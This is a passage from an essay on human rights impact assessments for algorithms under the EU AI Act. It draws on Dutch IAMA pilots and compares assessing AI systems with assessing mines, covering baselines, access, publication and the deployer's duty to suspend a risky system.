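Utrecht University designed the IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or FRAIA in English) for the Dutch Interior Ministry in 2021. It is a list of questions for lawyers, technical staff and policy officials to discuss together. The questions cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data the algorithm will use, how staff will use its results, and which rights it affects.

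*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots that the university and a government IT unit guided in 2023. The organisers first invited only municipalities but received too few applications. They then opened the pilots to other public bodies and still struggled to fill the places. Some organisations wanted to take part but could not tell whether their technology contained an algorithm or affected anyone's rights.

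Participants generally liked it, including people who had been sceptical. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles made decisions. But the process was slow, some questions seemed irrelevant, and teams struggled to bring together everyone they needed. They often did not know when an answer was good enough, and there was concern that people would give the answers they thought were expected. Straatman and colleagues helped to run the pilots, and Muis also helped to write the tool, so the problems they report are more persuasive than the praise. The praise also doesn't show that the discussions changed any system.

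Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, in *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, interviewed 15 people working on AI in Dutch public institutions. Their findings about the IAMA seem to rest mainly on two data scientists at national institutions. Data scientists thought the tool defined bias too loosely and gave no specific metrics. Teams did not know whether to prefer an alternative that was slightly less effective but intruded less on people's rights, or who should decide.

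Metrics would help with bias, although someone would still have to choose which ones to use. The question about alternatives is harder because it is the last step of the proportionality test. Judges hear arguments from both sides before deciding it, whereas these teams had only their own arguments.

People outside the institutions had almost no part in the assessments. Skoric and colleagues found that institutions were wary of involving them and had no process for doing so. Lawyers and privacy officers joined late, after colleagues had begun discussing terms such as bias.

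Utrecht University released a second version of the tool in February 2026. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) still presents it as an instrument for discussion and decision-making. The tool also covers non-AI algorithms, which the Act leaves out. That is sensible, since a simple rule can wrongly refuse a benefit as easily as a complicated model can.

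### A mine and an AI system compared

Mining assessments failed for lack of evidence, independence, good timing or anyone obliged to act. Software changes some of those conditions more than others.

| What mattered | At a mine | With an AI system | For the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded site | Most of the people affected live nearby | They may live anywhere, and may never use the system | Harder |
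| A baseline | Someone has to survey water, houses and incomes first | Earlier decisions may still be on file | Easier for decisions |
| People who know they are affected | They can see the pit and hear the blasting | Many never learn that a system was involved | Harder |
| Access | Outsiders can sample a river or talk to neighbours | The provider controls the model, and the deployer the records | Easier from inside, harder from outside |
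| Change over time | Mostly visible, over years | An update can change results overnight | Easier with logs, harder without |
| Publication | Usually the company's choice | Partly a legal duty | Somewhat easier |
| Power to stop | Closure is slow and expensive | The deployer can switch the system off | Easier in principle |

The missing boundary is a problem even for an honest deployer. Suppose ten cities use ten unrelated recruitment tools, and an applicant has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of them. If she applies to all ten, the chance that at least one recruiter reads her CV is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. If all ten cities buy the same tool, and it treats her CV the same way each time, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Each city's FRIA would look the same in both cases, so the harm would show up only in an assessment across all ten, like the sector-wide ones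 in Myanmar.

The clearest advantage of assessing an AI system rather than a mine is that it is easier to establish a baseline. Once blasting had started at the Marlin mine, nobody could survey the nearby houses as they had been before. A housing office that kept its files can still re-examine a sample of refusals from the year before it introduced the system and compare the error rate with this year's. It can also run a new system on live applications for a few months without showing caseworkers the results. Neither test covers people who were too afraid to apply, and re-examination works only if the staff do not simply defend their colleagues' decisions.

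A log of the system's version, its output and the official's final decision would show how often officials overrule the system, which FRA's interviewees mostly took on trust. Latonero and Agarwal argue that a single assessment, before or after launch, is not enough for systems that change constantly. The Dutch pilots suggest that few offices could repeat the whole assessment every month. It would be more realistic to repeat the counts monthly and the discussion only when a count or the system changes. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant whose appeal takes a year.

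Outsiders find it harder to check an AI system than a mine. CRIIRAD could take water from a stream near the Kayelekera mine without Paladin's help, but outsiders need a city's cooperation to test its recruitment tool. In Amsterdam, the journalists depended on the city to run their tests. Article 77 of the Act partly makes up for this by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work, and in some cases ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. FRA warns that these bodies may lack the staff and money to use these powers.

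People who don't know about a system cannot correct the assessor. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public. Six of them, all parents, discussed reading tools in schools, and only one had heard of such systems. In Spain, a person who was asked about the tool for spotting false complaints to the police replied, "how am I going to know how to complain?" The residents of Piquiá knew about the factories because they lived beside them. When a system is hidden, an assessor has to tell people it exists before asking what it has done to them.

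In AI, as in mining, whoever commissions an assessment decides what it examines. Goldcorp and its investors did not ask whether the mine should exist, and Facebook's assessors did not examine how News Feed spread hatred. The deployer of a recruitment tool could likewise assess how long the tool stores CVs but not how it ranks candidates. Risk hacking is the same problem in numerical assessments.

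### After the assessment is finished

The AI Act requires more disclosure than mining companies faced, but not full publication. Public bodies must register their use of most high-risk systems in a public EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. A bank that scores loan applicants must carry out a FRIA but does not have to register its use of the system in the database. According to FRA, there are also exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. People affected by systems in these areas may be imprisoned or denied protection, and they are among the least likely to learn about a system in any other way.

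It is also much easier to write a reassuring summary than a reassuring full assessment. The Dutch parliament has asked for the results of human rights assessments to appear in the national Algorithm Register, and the government has replied that organisations can publish them there. Publishing the full assessment by default, with any omissions explained, would come closer to what Harrison recommended for companies in 2013.

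The market surveillance authority also receives the results. In law enforcement, migration, asylum and the administration of justice, this is normally a data protection authority, which should at least have experience with DPIAs. Nobody has to approve a FRIA, so an authority that receives hundreds of them will probably read most of them only if someone complains.

Article 27 contains no rule on when a deployer must refuse to use a system, but Article 26(5) comes close to one. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system, and tell the provider and the authority, if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. So if the housing office does its FRIA honestly, it could be obliged to stop using the system, whereas no mining assessment could oblige Goldcorp to stop.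 The weakness is that the office itself judges, at least at first, what is acceptable. In most of the Dutch cases that Skoric and colleagues studied, it was not always clear who had the authority to make that decision.

Switching off software is easier than closing a mine, but it gets harder with time. Once an office has moved its experienced caseworkers to other jobs, stopping the system may mean that nobody processes applications for weeks. An office that wants to be able to stop the system has to decide before launch who may do so, at what error rate they would do it, and who would then handle the applications.
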